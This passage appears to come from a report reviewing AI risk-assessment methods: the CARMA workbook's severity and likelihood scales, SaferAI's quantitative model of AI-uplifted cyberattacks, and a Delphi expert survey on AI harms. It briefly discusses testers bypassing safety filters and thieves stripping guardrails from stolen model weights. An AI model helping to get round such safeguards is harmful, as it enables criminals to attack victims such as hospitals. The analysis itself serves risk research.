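Assessors must write down their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Assessors working in a team first make separate estimates. Where these differ widely, they compare their reasons, using a process adapted from the Delphi technique, and then adopt the highest remaining estimate. Choosing the highest estimate guards against complacency, but it gives one pessimist a lot of influence.

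To help with calibration, tables rate each aspect of a system from 1 to 9. Some of the upper levels are hard to take seriously. Level 8 for the richness of a system's world model involves "transcendent or alternate planes of existence", and it is unclear how to test for that.

### What the assessor fills in

The method comes with a workbook, which is a spreadsheet. An assessor completes it in this order:

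1. **Depth of the assessment.** The assessor picks one of 11 protocols and says whether one person or a team will do the work. For a standard assessment, PRA for AI, the project's website, recommends a team protocol called AML-120, which covers the ten groups and their interactions.
2. **Details of the system.** These include its version, whether the assessors can see the weights, which future versions the assessment covers, and any assumptions about security and guardrails. The assessor also sets a time frame, such as one year or five.
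3. **Scenarios.** For each group or aspect, the assessor describes an initiating event, the steps that follow and the final harm.
4. **Severity.** The assessor gives each scenario one or more of six levels, with reasons.
5. **Likelihood.** The assessor estimates each step, combines the estimates and chooses one of nine levels for the whole scenario.
6. **Evidence and doubts.** The assessor records assumptions, possible biases and the reasons for thinking that the search for scenarios has gone far enough, then moves on to the next group or aspect.
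7. **Further analysis.** Depending on the protocol, the assessor adds scenarios for interactions between aspects or for the propagation operators.

The spreadsheet looks up a risk level for each scenario. It produces a report card showing the highest risk level in each group and overall, a grid counting the scenarios with each combination of severity and likelihood, and a permanent log of the reasoning. It can also sort the results into six kinds of societal breakdown, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

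Taking the highest level stops many minor risks from diluting a serious one, but a team can lower the reported level by splitting a scenario into narrower ones. If a scenario with a 5% chance is divided into ten with a 0.5% chance each, each falls one likelihood band lower, which usually lowers its risk level too, and the report card doesn't add them back together. A careful reader could still notice the ten scenarios in the same cell of the grid.

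### Six levels of severity and nine of likelihood

The severity scale runs from harm severity level 1 (HSL-1) to HSL-6. It covers deaths and damage, as well as lost jobs, international conflict, the economy, the environment and social disorder.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | Published examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | A bad multi-car crash; a $20 million theft |
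| HSL-2, tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more | A plane crash; a $500 million scam |
| HSL-3, severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more | The 9/11 attacks; Hurricane Katrina |
| HSL-4, devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more | The Iraq War; Brexit |
| HSL-5, extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more | A pandemic worse than Covid-19; the Second World War |
| HSL-6, globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more | A long-incubation Ebola pandemic; a third world war |

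The steps between levels get larger towards the top. Wisakanto and colleagues obtained the death thresholds by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, beginning with 21, 34 and 55, and rounding. Two other published figures look like misprints. The lower levels equate one death with $10 million, which would put HSL-4 at $400 billion, but the published figure is $40 billion. The unemployment threshold is 12 million people at HSL-4 but only 15,000 at HSL-5.

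The likelihood levels run from LL-0 to LL-8, and most cover a factor of ten. The table below shows the odds for each level and the risk level, from 0 to 9, for each combination of likelihood and severity.

| Likelihood within the time frame | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8: 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
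| LL-6: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3: 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2: 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1: 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0: 1 in 1 trillion or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

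The risk levels roughly follow the expected number of deaths. A 1 in 100 chance of killing 700 people means 7 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing 500 million means 5, so both get risk level 6. This is more consistent than many risk matrices, whose cells are often coloured with little quantitative basis.

The bottom of the likelihood scale has no level for odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 trillion. An assessor who thinks a global catastrophe has a 1 in 1 billion chance could round up and get a 6, or round down and get a 0. Nobody can estimate such odds reliably for AI, so the choice may depend on what the assessor wants the report card to show.

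The rating of the hospital attack that Tarn assessed depends heavily on the scale used. For the EU Code, Tarn put the chance at 2% to 10% and the damage at €100 million to €2 billion. Treating euros and dollars as roughly equal puts the attack at LL-7 and HSL-1 or HSL-2 on the CARMA scale, for a risk level of 4 or 5. The EBIOS team had rated the same attack G5, the highest severity on its scale. The CARMA scale leaves far more room above a regional disaster, though the top level of each scale has no upper limit.

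### No published assessment of a real model

No one seems to have published results from applying the whole method to a named model. When the paper came out, the workbook was an early test version, and Wisakanto and colleagues said they planned to publish case studies. The project's website listed a detailed case study among its upcoming updates.

Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the method during its development. Wisakanto and colleagues report that these experts liked how it breaks down scenarios and works in both directions, and that they asked for exercises to train assessors before they start. This feedback is useful for the design, but it doesn't show that the ratings are accurate or that two teams would rate the same model similarly. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, call the approach "robust and defensible", but that claim is premature until outsiders have a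 worked assessment to check. A good first test would be to have two teams assess the same model separately and compare their logs.

### Broad coverage and hundreds of judgements

An EBIOS team starts from a few feared events, so it can miss a harm that affects none of the assets on its list. The CARMA team includes society and the biosphere from the start and tries to cover the whole range of hazards, whether or not they involve an attacker. However, assessors may also work backwards from an impact domain, much as an EBIOS team works from a feared event.

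Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that they give up depth for breadth. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" over an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is reasonable for AI, because its worst failures may be ones that nobody has listed yet.

The CARMA method requires a very large number of judgements. An EBIOS team that follows ANSSI's advice rates at most 18 attack paths. If a team using the deepest CARMA protocols writes three scenarios for each of 60 aspects and divides each scenario into four steps, it has to estimate 720 step probabilities and 180 severities. Few people know enough about both ecosystems and computer security to do this well, and a tired team will probably start copying its earlier answers. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the effort required may be prohibitive for smaller organisations or urgent decisions.

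A developer could combine the two approaches by scanning all the aspects once for each new generation of models, then studying the few most serious scenarios in the detail that an EBIOS team gives to an attack path.

### Missing failure rates

The main objection is that there is no data to support the probabilities. The 2% for each generator in the nuclear example would come from records of thousands of attempts to start similar machines. No such failure rates exist for the parts of a language model, and it isn't clear what the parts would be. Khlaaf, a safety engineer, included the "limitations of hardware methodologies" among her key points in *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (2023). Wisakanto and colleagues largely accept the problem, and compare assessing a modern AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

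Misuse adds another difficulty because attackers, unlike equipment such as a generator, learn from failure. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that someone who fails at 100 phishing attacks learns from them before trying the next. Treating the attempts as independent would therefore understate the chance of eventual success.

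Wisakanto and colleagues reply that people will make decisions about these systems anyway, and that a written judgement is better than a hidden one. If a company calls a risk "acceptable" without explaining why, nobody can say where the reasoning went wrong. If it writes down a 50% chance of misuse within a year, critics can challenge that figure and the team can revise it when new evidence arrives. Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst, similarly objects that purely qualitative methods often mix facts with the preferences of the people making the decision. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* argues that tests establish only a lower limit on how dangerous a model is, so assessors have to rely more on theory and expert opinion.

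The reply is a good defence of writing things down but a much weaker defence of the resulting number. A log can make a guess easier to criticise, but a report card can also make it look like a measurement. Touzet and colleagues, who favour putting numbers on AI risks, warn that people tend to give figures too much weight, particularly precise-looking ones. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may not be perfectly reproducible, that validating them is hard and that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously distort them. A developer could reasonably use the risk levels to decide which scenarios to investigate first, but a regulator shouldn't yet base a decision to approve or ban a model on the difference between a 6 and a 7.

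### Misuse and stolen weights

The method suits misuse fairly well because the three-part formula describes a misuse scenario, and assessors can use test results as evidence for individual steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of testers who get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. That figure is a better starting point than intuition for estimating a real attacker's chance of success, though the real chance may not be 30%.

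Assessors must also consider how often the opportunity for each step arises during the time frame. This accounts for the large number of ill-intentioned customers, which Tarn had to add to its EBIOS study itself. Their combined chance of success is about 86%, which falls into LL-8, the highest band. Assessors still have to guess how many such customers there are.

One of the propagation operators, "targeted misuse", covers people who use a system for a specific malicious purpose. The recommended AML-120 protocol doesn't include the operators, so assessors who follow it can still write misuse scenarios, but they don't have to check each pathway for misuse.

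Weight theft gets less attention. None of the 60 or so aspects deals specifically with it, and the closest are system cybersecurity, access control and release process. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* distinguishes the project's work from traditional security assessments, which protect AI systems from outside threats. Its examples of initiating events include retraining that changes a model's behaviour and a hostile user bypassing a model's safeguards, but not theft.

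An assessor at Tarn could still build a theft pathway. In it, an intruder exploits weak cybersecurity to copy the weights, removes the guardrails ("disalignment", as Wisakanto and colleagues call it), and sells the altered model to criminals who attack hospitals. Unlike many security studies, this analysis would cover the people harmed by the theft as well as the loss of the weights.

But the assessor has to consider that the weights could be stolen. If she lists "the weights remain on our servers" among the assumptions about the system, she has excluded theft before the scan begins. The log records the assumption, so a reviewer can still object.

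The time frame is also a problem. If Tarn assesses risks over one year and a thief copies the weights in month eleven, almost all the harm falls outside the assessment. A five-year frame would capture more of it, but the assessor would have to estimate what criminals could do with an old model and tools that don't exist yet. Theft also makes many other scenarios more likely at once, since every buyer of the stolen model can skip the safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest modeling pathways that overlap in this way with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events with conditional probabilities attached. The standard report card would still show only the worst of these pathways.

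## A numerical model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The CARMA method sorts scenarios into broad likelihood bands. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to be more exact about one kind of misuse. In December 2025 it published estimates of the yearly damage, in dollars, from nine types of cyberattack with and without AI (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). This seems to be the most detailed published attempt to quantify the misuse of AI.

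Developers usually measure what a model can do and add safeguards when its capabilities cross a threshold, as they do under the EU Code's tiers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that such thresholds measure only the source of a risk, not the risk itself. They want developers to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level, there is a 90% chance that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. A regulator could then compare that figure with a limit. American aviation rules already set this kind of limit, requiring that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

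SaferAI's figures aren't ready for that use. Murray and colleagues call them illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Attempts, chances and damage

The method multiplies how often people attempt an attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. It splits the first of these into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, which gives

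$$R = N \times A \times P \times D$$

where $R$ is the expected annual loss, $N$ the number of attackers, $A$ the attempts per attacker per year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage per success.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 criminal groups each try to extort 50 companies a year, which makes 1,000 attempts. Each attempt has four steps that must all succeed: getting in (50% chance), taking control of a machine (50%), spreading through the network (80%) and locking the files (50%). Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of success, or 100 successful attacks a year. If each causes $1 million in losses, the expected annual loss is $100 million.

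Now suppose the groups get an AI model that makes them a little better at everything. It raises their chance of getting in from 50% to 60%, so the chance of completing all four steps rises from 10% to 12%.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
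| Expected annual loss | $100 million | $198 million | 1.98 |

None of the four quantities rises by more than a quarter, but the total almost doubles. The total is also sensitive to any single estimate. If an expert estimates that AI would attract 40 groups instead of 25, the total becomes $317 million.

A mistake about a probability can change the estimated loss only so much, because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of groups has no fixed maximum. Even if AI made attackers certain to get in, the loss in the table would rise only to $330 million.

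### Step 1: choosing nine scenarios

There are too many possible cyberattacks to model them all, so Murray and colleagues combined lists of attackers, targets and methods, then narrowed the combinations with the help of four cybersecurity experts. They kept attacks that had been common and that AI seemed likely to help with, and dropped unrealistic or repetitive ones.

They describe attackers with a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1, an amateur, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. ("OC" stands for operational capacity.)

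| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Redirecting invoice payments through deceptive emails |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Organisations with sensitive data, such as clinics and law firms | Stealing data and threatening to publish it |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing login details and selling them |
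| OC3: about ten professionals with about $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic so that it fails |
| OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| OC4: a leading cyber-capable institution | A regional electricity company | Causing a local blackout |
| OC4 | A large electricity company | Causing a blackout for about a million customers |
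| OC5: a top-priority state operation | A weapons and aerospace company | Stealing designs |

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In these scenarios the attackers also steal data and threaten to publish it. The OC3 group is much like the group that the EU Code's drafters expect companies to keep away from their model weights. The two ransomware scenarios differ in the size of their target, as do the two blackout scenarios, to test whether AI would let the same attackers take on better-defended victims.

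Choosing common attacks makes data easier to find but favours familiar harms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that companies identify worst-case scenarios, using precedents such as NotPetya, a destructive program that spread between companies in 2017. That approach would be more likely to include a rare disaster, but much less evidence would support its numbers.

### Steps 2 and 3: building the scenarios and estimating the baseline

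In the second step, the team divides each attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives, or "tactics". The model includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack. Murray and colleagues decided against drawing a detailed tree of routes through a typical network because networks differ a great deal, data on specific ones are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate far more numbers.

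The third step is to estimate the risk if AI gave attackers no meaningful help. The team used police and government reports, surveys, press coverage and data from security companies, and had one expert review each scenario. The evidence can be thin, as in the estimate for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. In many ransomware attacks, an operator supplies the software and "affiliates" carry out the attack. To estimate how many ten-person groups fit the scenario, the team started with a rough guess of 700 affiliates and narrowed it down.

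| Assumption | Affiliates left |
|---|---|
| The eight main operators have this many affiliates | 700 |
| About a third are groups of around ten people | 200 |
| 40% of those attack firms of this size | 80 |
| 40% of those both lock files and steal data | 32 |
| 29% of those get in by exploiting a software flaw | About 10 |

The range around this estimate is 1 to 40 groups, which seems fair because many of the percentages come from surveys about something slightly different.

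The team had three estimates for the number of attempts per year. A ten-person group could probably manage about 150, reported successes implied 350, and a group that wanted one ransom a month would need 400. The team chose 200. However, the two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, whereas multiplying the success probabilities of the scenario's stages gives 6.4%. At that rate, the two estimates would rise to about 550 and 625, both above the team's upper bound of 500.

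A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Of this, $650,000 is the cost of recovery and $165,000 is the average ransom, counting the 70% of victims who pay nothing. The baseline is therefore

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year.}$$

The team checked this against worldwide ransom payments. If every affiliate earned about as much per person as the groups in the scenario, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. This gives some support to the ransom estimate, but ransoms are only a fifth of the damage in this scenario, and the comparison does little to test the estimate of recovery costs.

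### Step 4: choosing benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring what a model can do. Murray and colleagues reviewed about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to mark the answers. The two they kept were Cybench, which consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

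The team ranked the tasks by difficulty so that it could describe a model by the hardest task that model can solve. For Cybench, it used the fastest human team's time on each task. BountyBench has no equivalent, so the team had an AI model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and asked an expert to check part of the result.

Real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, however. The best BountyBench result available to the team came from OpenAI's o3, which found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The team added these ranks to get 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated o3 as a model that could solve only the 14 easiest tasks. This gives o3 a single level but ignores the three much harder tasks it solved. If one of those tasks is the best guide to what a criminal needs,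 the level is too low.

### Step 5: asking experts about uplift

Nobody has data showing how much more often real attacks succeed when the attacker's AI model can solve a given puzzle. The best evidence would be a controlled study in which some people attempt an attack with AI and others without it. But such studies are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with a state's elite hackers or with models that don't exist yet. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts to estimate this effect, but used human experts only for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms.

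Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. The procedure is a variant of the Delphi technique called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For each of five benchmark tasks, the experts assumed that attackers had a model able to solve that task and every easier one, then estimated ten quantities in the scenario. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons at an online workshop and estimated again individually. Each expert had to produce 50 sets of estimates per round, so the process takes weeks or months.

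The discussion was probably as useful as the numbers. Some experts doubted that AI would bring in many new groups, because the hardest part of becoming an affiliate isn't technical. LockBit, once the leading operator, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, for example. Others thought new groups could use old ransomware code without becoming affiliates. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom.

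The experts gave fairly similar estimates of probabilities, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, varied much more, and the spread grew as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task.

Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time. Instead, the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers. For the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated specialists' estimates of probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average, and their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated specialists sometimes expected less uplift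 from a model that could solve a harder task, although they had been told it could solve all the easier ones too.

Agreement on the probabilities is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either group is right, because the human answers are guesses and there is no outcome to check them against.

### Step 6: combining the estimates

The team turned each expert's answers into probability distributions, which show how likely that expert considers each possible value. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew one value from each of that expert's distributions and multiplied them. Repeating this 100,000 times (a *Monte Carlo simulation*) produced a range of totals that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts. Multiplying the best guesses together would have given a total with no indication of the uncertainty.

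For quantities such as the number of groups, the mean of each distribution is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the minimum, $m$ the most likely value and $b$ the maximum. If an expert's minimum is 1 group, the most likely value 10 and the maximum 60, the mean is about 17. The high maximum pulls it well above the best guess.

The team stores all of this as a Bayesian network, so changing the benchmark result updates everything that depends on it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also uses Bayesian networks, to help decision-makers set limits for AI-enabled attacks.

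### The results and their ranges

The table shows the expected annual damage from ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, as estimated by the simulated specialists.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art in October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Can solve the hardest tasks used from both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

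The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. The $102 million baseline is a simple product of best guesses. The most likely value, $103 million, is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose mean is much higher, so the small gap between the two figures doesn't show that AI adds almost nothing.

The human experts expected much more uplift for this scenario than the simulated specialists did, with increases in total risk that were in some cases more than ten times as large. The totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore also be too low, since no human experts estimated the uplift for them.

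The AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for deceptive emails. A model able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks increased it further. No single factor explained most of the increase in every scenario, since AI made attacks more likely to succeed in some and more numerous or more damaging in others. In the paired scenarios, AI led more groups to attack small firms but hardly any more to attack large ones, although a very capable model did attract more attackers to large electricity companies.

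In the two remaining scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated specialists argued that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That may have been partly true in 2025, although skilled attackers could stop using a tool that got in their way. Murray and colleagues point to another cause: the simulated specialists often gave narrower ranges than the baseline. In the earlier example, replacing a range of 1 to 60 groups with one of 5 to 15 lowers the mean from 17 to 10, and the expected damage by about two fifths, even though the best guess is still 10.

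Adding up the nine totals wouldn't give a sound estimate of the damage from all cyberattacks, because the scenarios are narrow, with large gaps between them, and can also overlap. For example, a criminal who steals login details in one scenario may sell them to a ransomware group, and the damage from that group's attacks counts towards the total for the theft.

### What the numbers depend on

The link between benchmarks and real attacks is the weakest part of the numerical model. An AI model that can find flaws in real software would plausibly help someone break into a company, but it is much less clear how solving hacking puzzles relates to negotiating a ransom. Murray and colleagues use Cybench for this stage because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, which might indicate how well the attackers can lock the files, but they admit that the fit is poor. They also have no benchmark for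 deceiving people, which is central to the scenario with the largest uplift. A simulated company network, like the one Tarn used for the EU Code, would probably be a better guide because the AI model has to complete a whole attack rather than isolated tasks.

The stages of an attack also depend on one another. Suppose that half of all firms have weak defences, against which each of two stages succeeds 90% of the time, and half have strong ones, against which each succeeds 10% of the time. The average chance of completing both stages is then 41%. This is higher than the 25% obtained by multiplying the average success rates of the two stages, 50% each, because a firm that failed to stop the first stage is probably one of the weak ones. To allow for this, the team asks experts how likely each stage is to succeed if the previous one has. This is the right question, but it is hard to answer, and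 an expert who gives the ordinary average will underestimate the risk.

The four main quantities also influence one another, but the model leaves this out. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more groups will try them. If losses rise, companies will spend more on defence, and they may use AI to find their own flaws first. Murray and colleagues left out new defences partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but it is a poor assumption for a longer forecast.

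A simpler method would be to show experts a new AI model and ask them directly for the total damage. They could account for these reactions and anything else the equation omits, but each expert might imagine a different attack, and it would be hard to tell why their totals differed. SaferAI's approach shows where experts disagree, but it imposes its own equation on everyone. A good test would be to use both methods and investigate any large gap between the totals.

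Experts may also be anchored to the AI models they know. Murray and colleagues worry that showing reviewers a finished baseline will draw their estimates towards it, and something similar probably happens when people try to imagine a model far better than any they have used. The simulated specialists can be anchored too, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned about AI from texts written before its own release. Its Cybench score also defined the state of the art, so for eight scenarios a 2025 model was estimating how dangerous models like itself would be.

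### Overtaken by the models of 2026

The state-of-the-art estimates rest on a Cybench score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a BountyBench score of 12.5% for o3. The BountyBench score was already out of date because the benchmark's public ranking had no results for newer models, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated the uplift as a result. Models released in 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, are far more capable than either. The estimates for a model that can solve the hardest tasks therefore probably reflect current risk better, but they are a poor guide to the risk from more capable models. Once a model can solve every task in a benchmark, a better model gets the same score, so the estimated risk stops rising.

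SaferAI doesn't seem to have published new estimates for these models. Updating the benchmark scores would take an afternoon, but replacing the benchmarks with harder ones would be slow and expensive because experts would have to make new judgements.

The model's scale of attackers may need revising too. The team left out combinations such as an amateur attacking a power station because they seemed unrealistic. Anthropic has since analysed how attackers use its models, and found that the most technically sophisticated are no longer the only ones who can work through every stage of an attack. A group's budget and experience have therefore become a weaker guide to what it can attempt. This doesn't mean that an amateur can now cause a blackout, because each stage is much easier to complete against a small firm than against an electricity company.

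### Misuse that the model leaves out

The nine scenarios measure harm only in dollars. If ransomware closed a hospital, the model would count the ransom and the cost of restoring the computers but not the patients who died. The criminal group that Tarn assessed would fit most easily into the ransomware scenarios, but those scenarios would miss the main reason to worry about the group.

SaferAI's model omits some dangerous attacks altogether. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* deals with programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. Worms are hard to fit into SaferAI's equation because one successful attempt can reach thousands of victims that nobody chose. The largest blackout in SaferAI's scenarios affects about a million customers. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a blackout would have to affect around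 100 million people for roughly a week to cost $100 billion. Past cyberattacks on power grids have all been at least thousands of times smaller. GovAI found no single technical obstacle whose removal would make a $100 billion attack possible, which suggests that an AI model's score on any one kind of task would be a poor warning sign.

A new kind of attack is even harder to include. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Somebody would have to guess how many would try once AI made it feasible. Murray and colleagues concede that this is a different problem from estimating how much AI adds to an existing crime, and that an attack nobody has thought of needs a different method.

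The method could in principle cover other misuse. Murray and colleagues designed it for all four of the EU Code's compulsory risks, though not for slow social changes such as job losses. They suggest that the risk from biological weapons may be easier to check in one respect, because the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit. But that limit applies only to how often attacks happened with the tools available then, not to the number of attempts with a much better model or the number of deaths from a single successful attack.

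The simulation also caps damage at a level that nobody has justified. Each quantity's distribution must end at a maximum, which a computer calculates from the expert's range. The maximum makes the calculation easier and prevents absurd results, but it comes from the shape of the curve rather than from any fact about the world. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme losses may need a separate model.

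Finally, the estimates assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer like Tarn could reduce the risk with safeguards. If these denied any useful help to half of the attackers in the round-number example, the expected loss would fall from $198 million to about $149 million. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because people can still get around those of even the best models. If the weights are stolen, full access is the correct assumption. The numerical model is therefore a better description of what a thief's customers could do than of what Tarn's customers could do, but it doesn't estimate how likely the theft is.

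## A five-level severity scale put to 272 experts

SaferAI's figures measure harm only in dollars and cover one kind of misuse. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk could do by 2030. The experts used a five-level scale that covers deaths, financial losses and harms such as the collapse of democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, they gave on average at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carry on as they are.

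That result is alarming, but its meaning depends heavily on what the scale counts as a catastrophe.

### Three rounds of answers

The researchers used the Delphi technique, which Koessler and Schuett recommended to AI companies. Experts give their answers, see the group's answers without names, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous colleague to sway the others, and the chance to revise can clear up disagreements caused by misreading a definition.

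The researchers looked for people with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions on AI risk and governance. They emailed experts they had identified and asked them to suggest colleagues. Of the 826 people invited in these two ways, 163 completed the survey. The researchers also approached people through professional networks and published a form for people to nominate themselves. Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

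Many panellists are among the paper's 188 authors. The author list includes Murray, Ziosi, Gipiškis and Jackson, who all worked on methods or reviews described earlier, so the study isn't a fully independent check on that work.

The first of three rounds took place in September 2025 and the last in November, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The 24 risks come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

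For each risk, the experts considered two scenarios over the five years to September 2030. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the second description short because they feared a figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

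### From minor injuries to the end of humanity

The researchers adapted their scale from CSET's framework for AI harm and from work by Simon Mylius of MIT. The scale covers ten areas of harm, four of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities | At most a contained leak of basic data |
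| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Anything from a breach affecting over 1 million people to widespread surveillance |
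| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The financial column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In an early version, a catastrophe began at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey found this too low, and some kinds of damage already exceed it every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left "severe" ending at $10 billion. One expert asked where to put a loss between the two. The researchers reply that another level would have made the survey harder to complete without making the answers much more precise. That may be true, but they could have closed the gap by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

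Comparing the columns is harder. The scale puts election interference at "minor", the same level as a $500,000 loss, though few voters would consider the two equally bad. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across columns, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They argue that a single scale for 24 risks will inevitably be somewhat imprecise, and that agreeing on better levels would take a separate Delphi study. This is a fair defence of using the scale to start a discussion, but a weaker one of ranking risks by small differences in their scores.

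### Why experts had 100 points to distribute

For each risk, every expert spread 100 points across the five severity levels. Choosing a single level would have hidden how unsure they were.

One expert on discrimination by AI put 70 points on "substantial" and 30 on "severe" under business as usual. The expert thought that biased systems for hiring, credit and healthcare would probably cause large losses, and might shut whole groups out of jobs or housing. Weighting each level by its points gives the average severity:

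$$0.70 \times 3 + 0.30 \times 4 = 3.3$$

Now imagine a second expert who is much less certain and gives the five levels 10, 15, 30, 25 and 20 points:

$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 2 + 0.30 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 4 + 0.20 \times 5 = 3.3$$

The averages are identical, but the first expert rules out a catastrophe and the second gives it a 20% chance. If both had picked only the level they thought most likely, both would have picked "substantial". The average is also questionable because the levels are only ranks, and the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" may be far larger than the one from "negligible" to "minor". The points each expert puts on the top level are therefore more informative than the average.

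### Results with and without new safeguards

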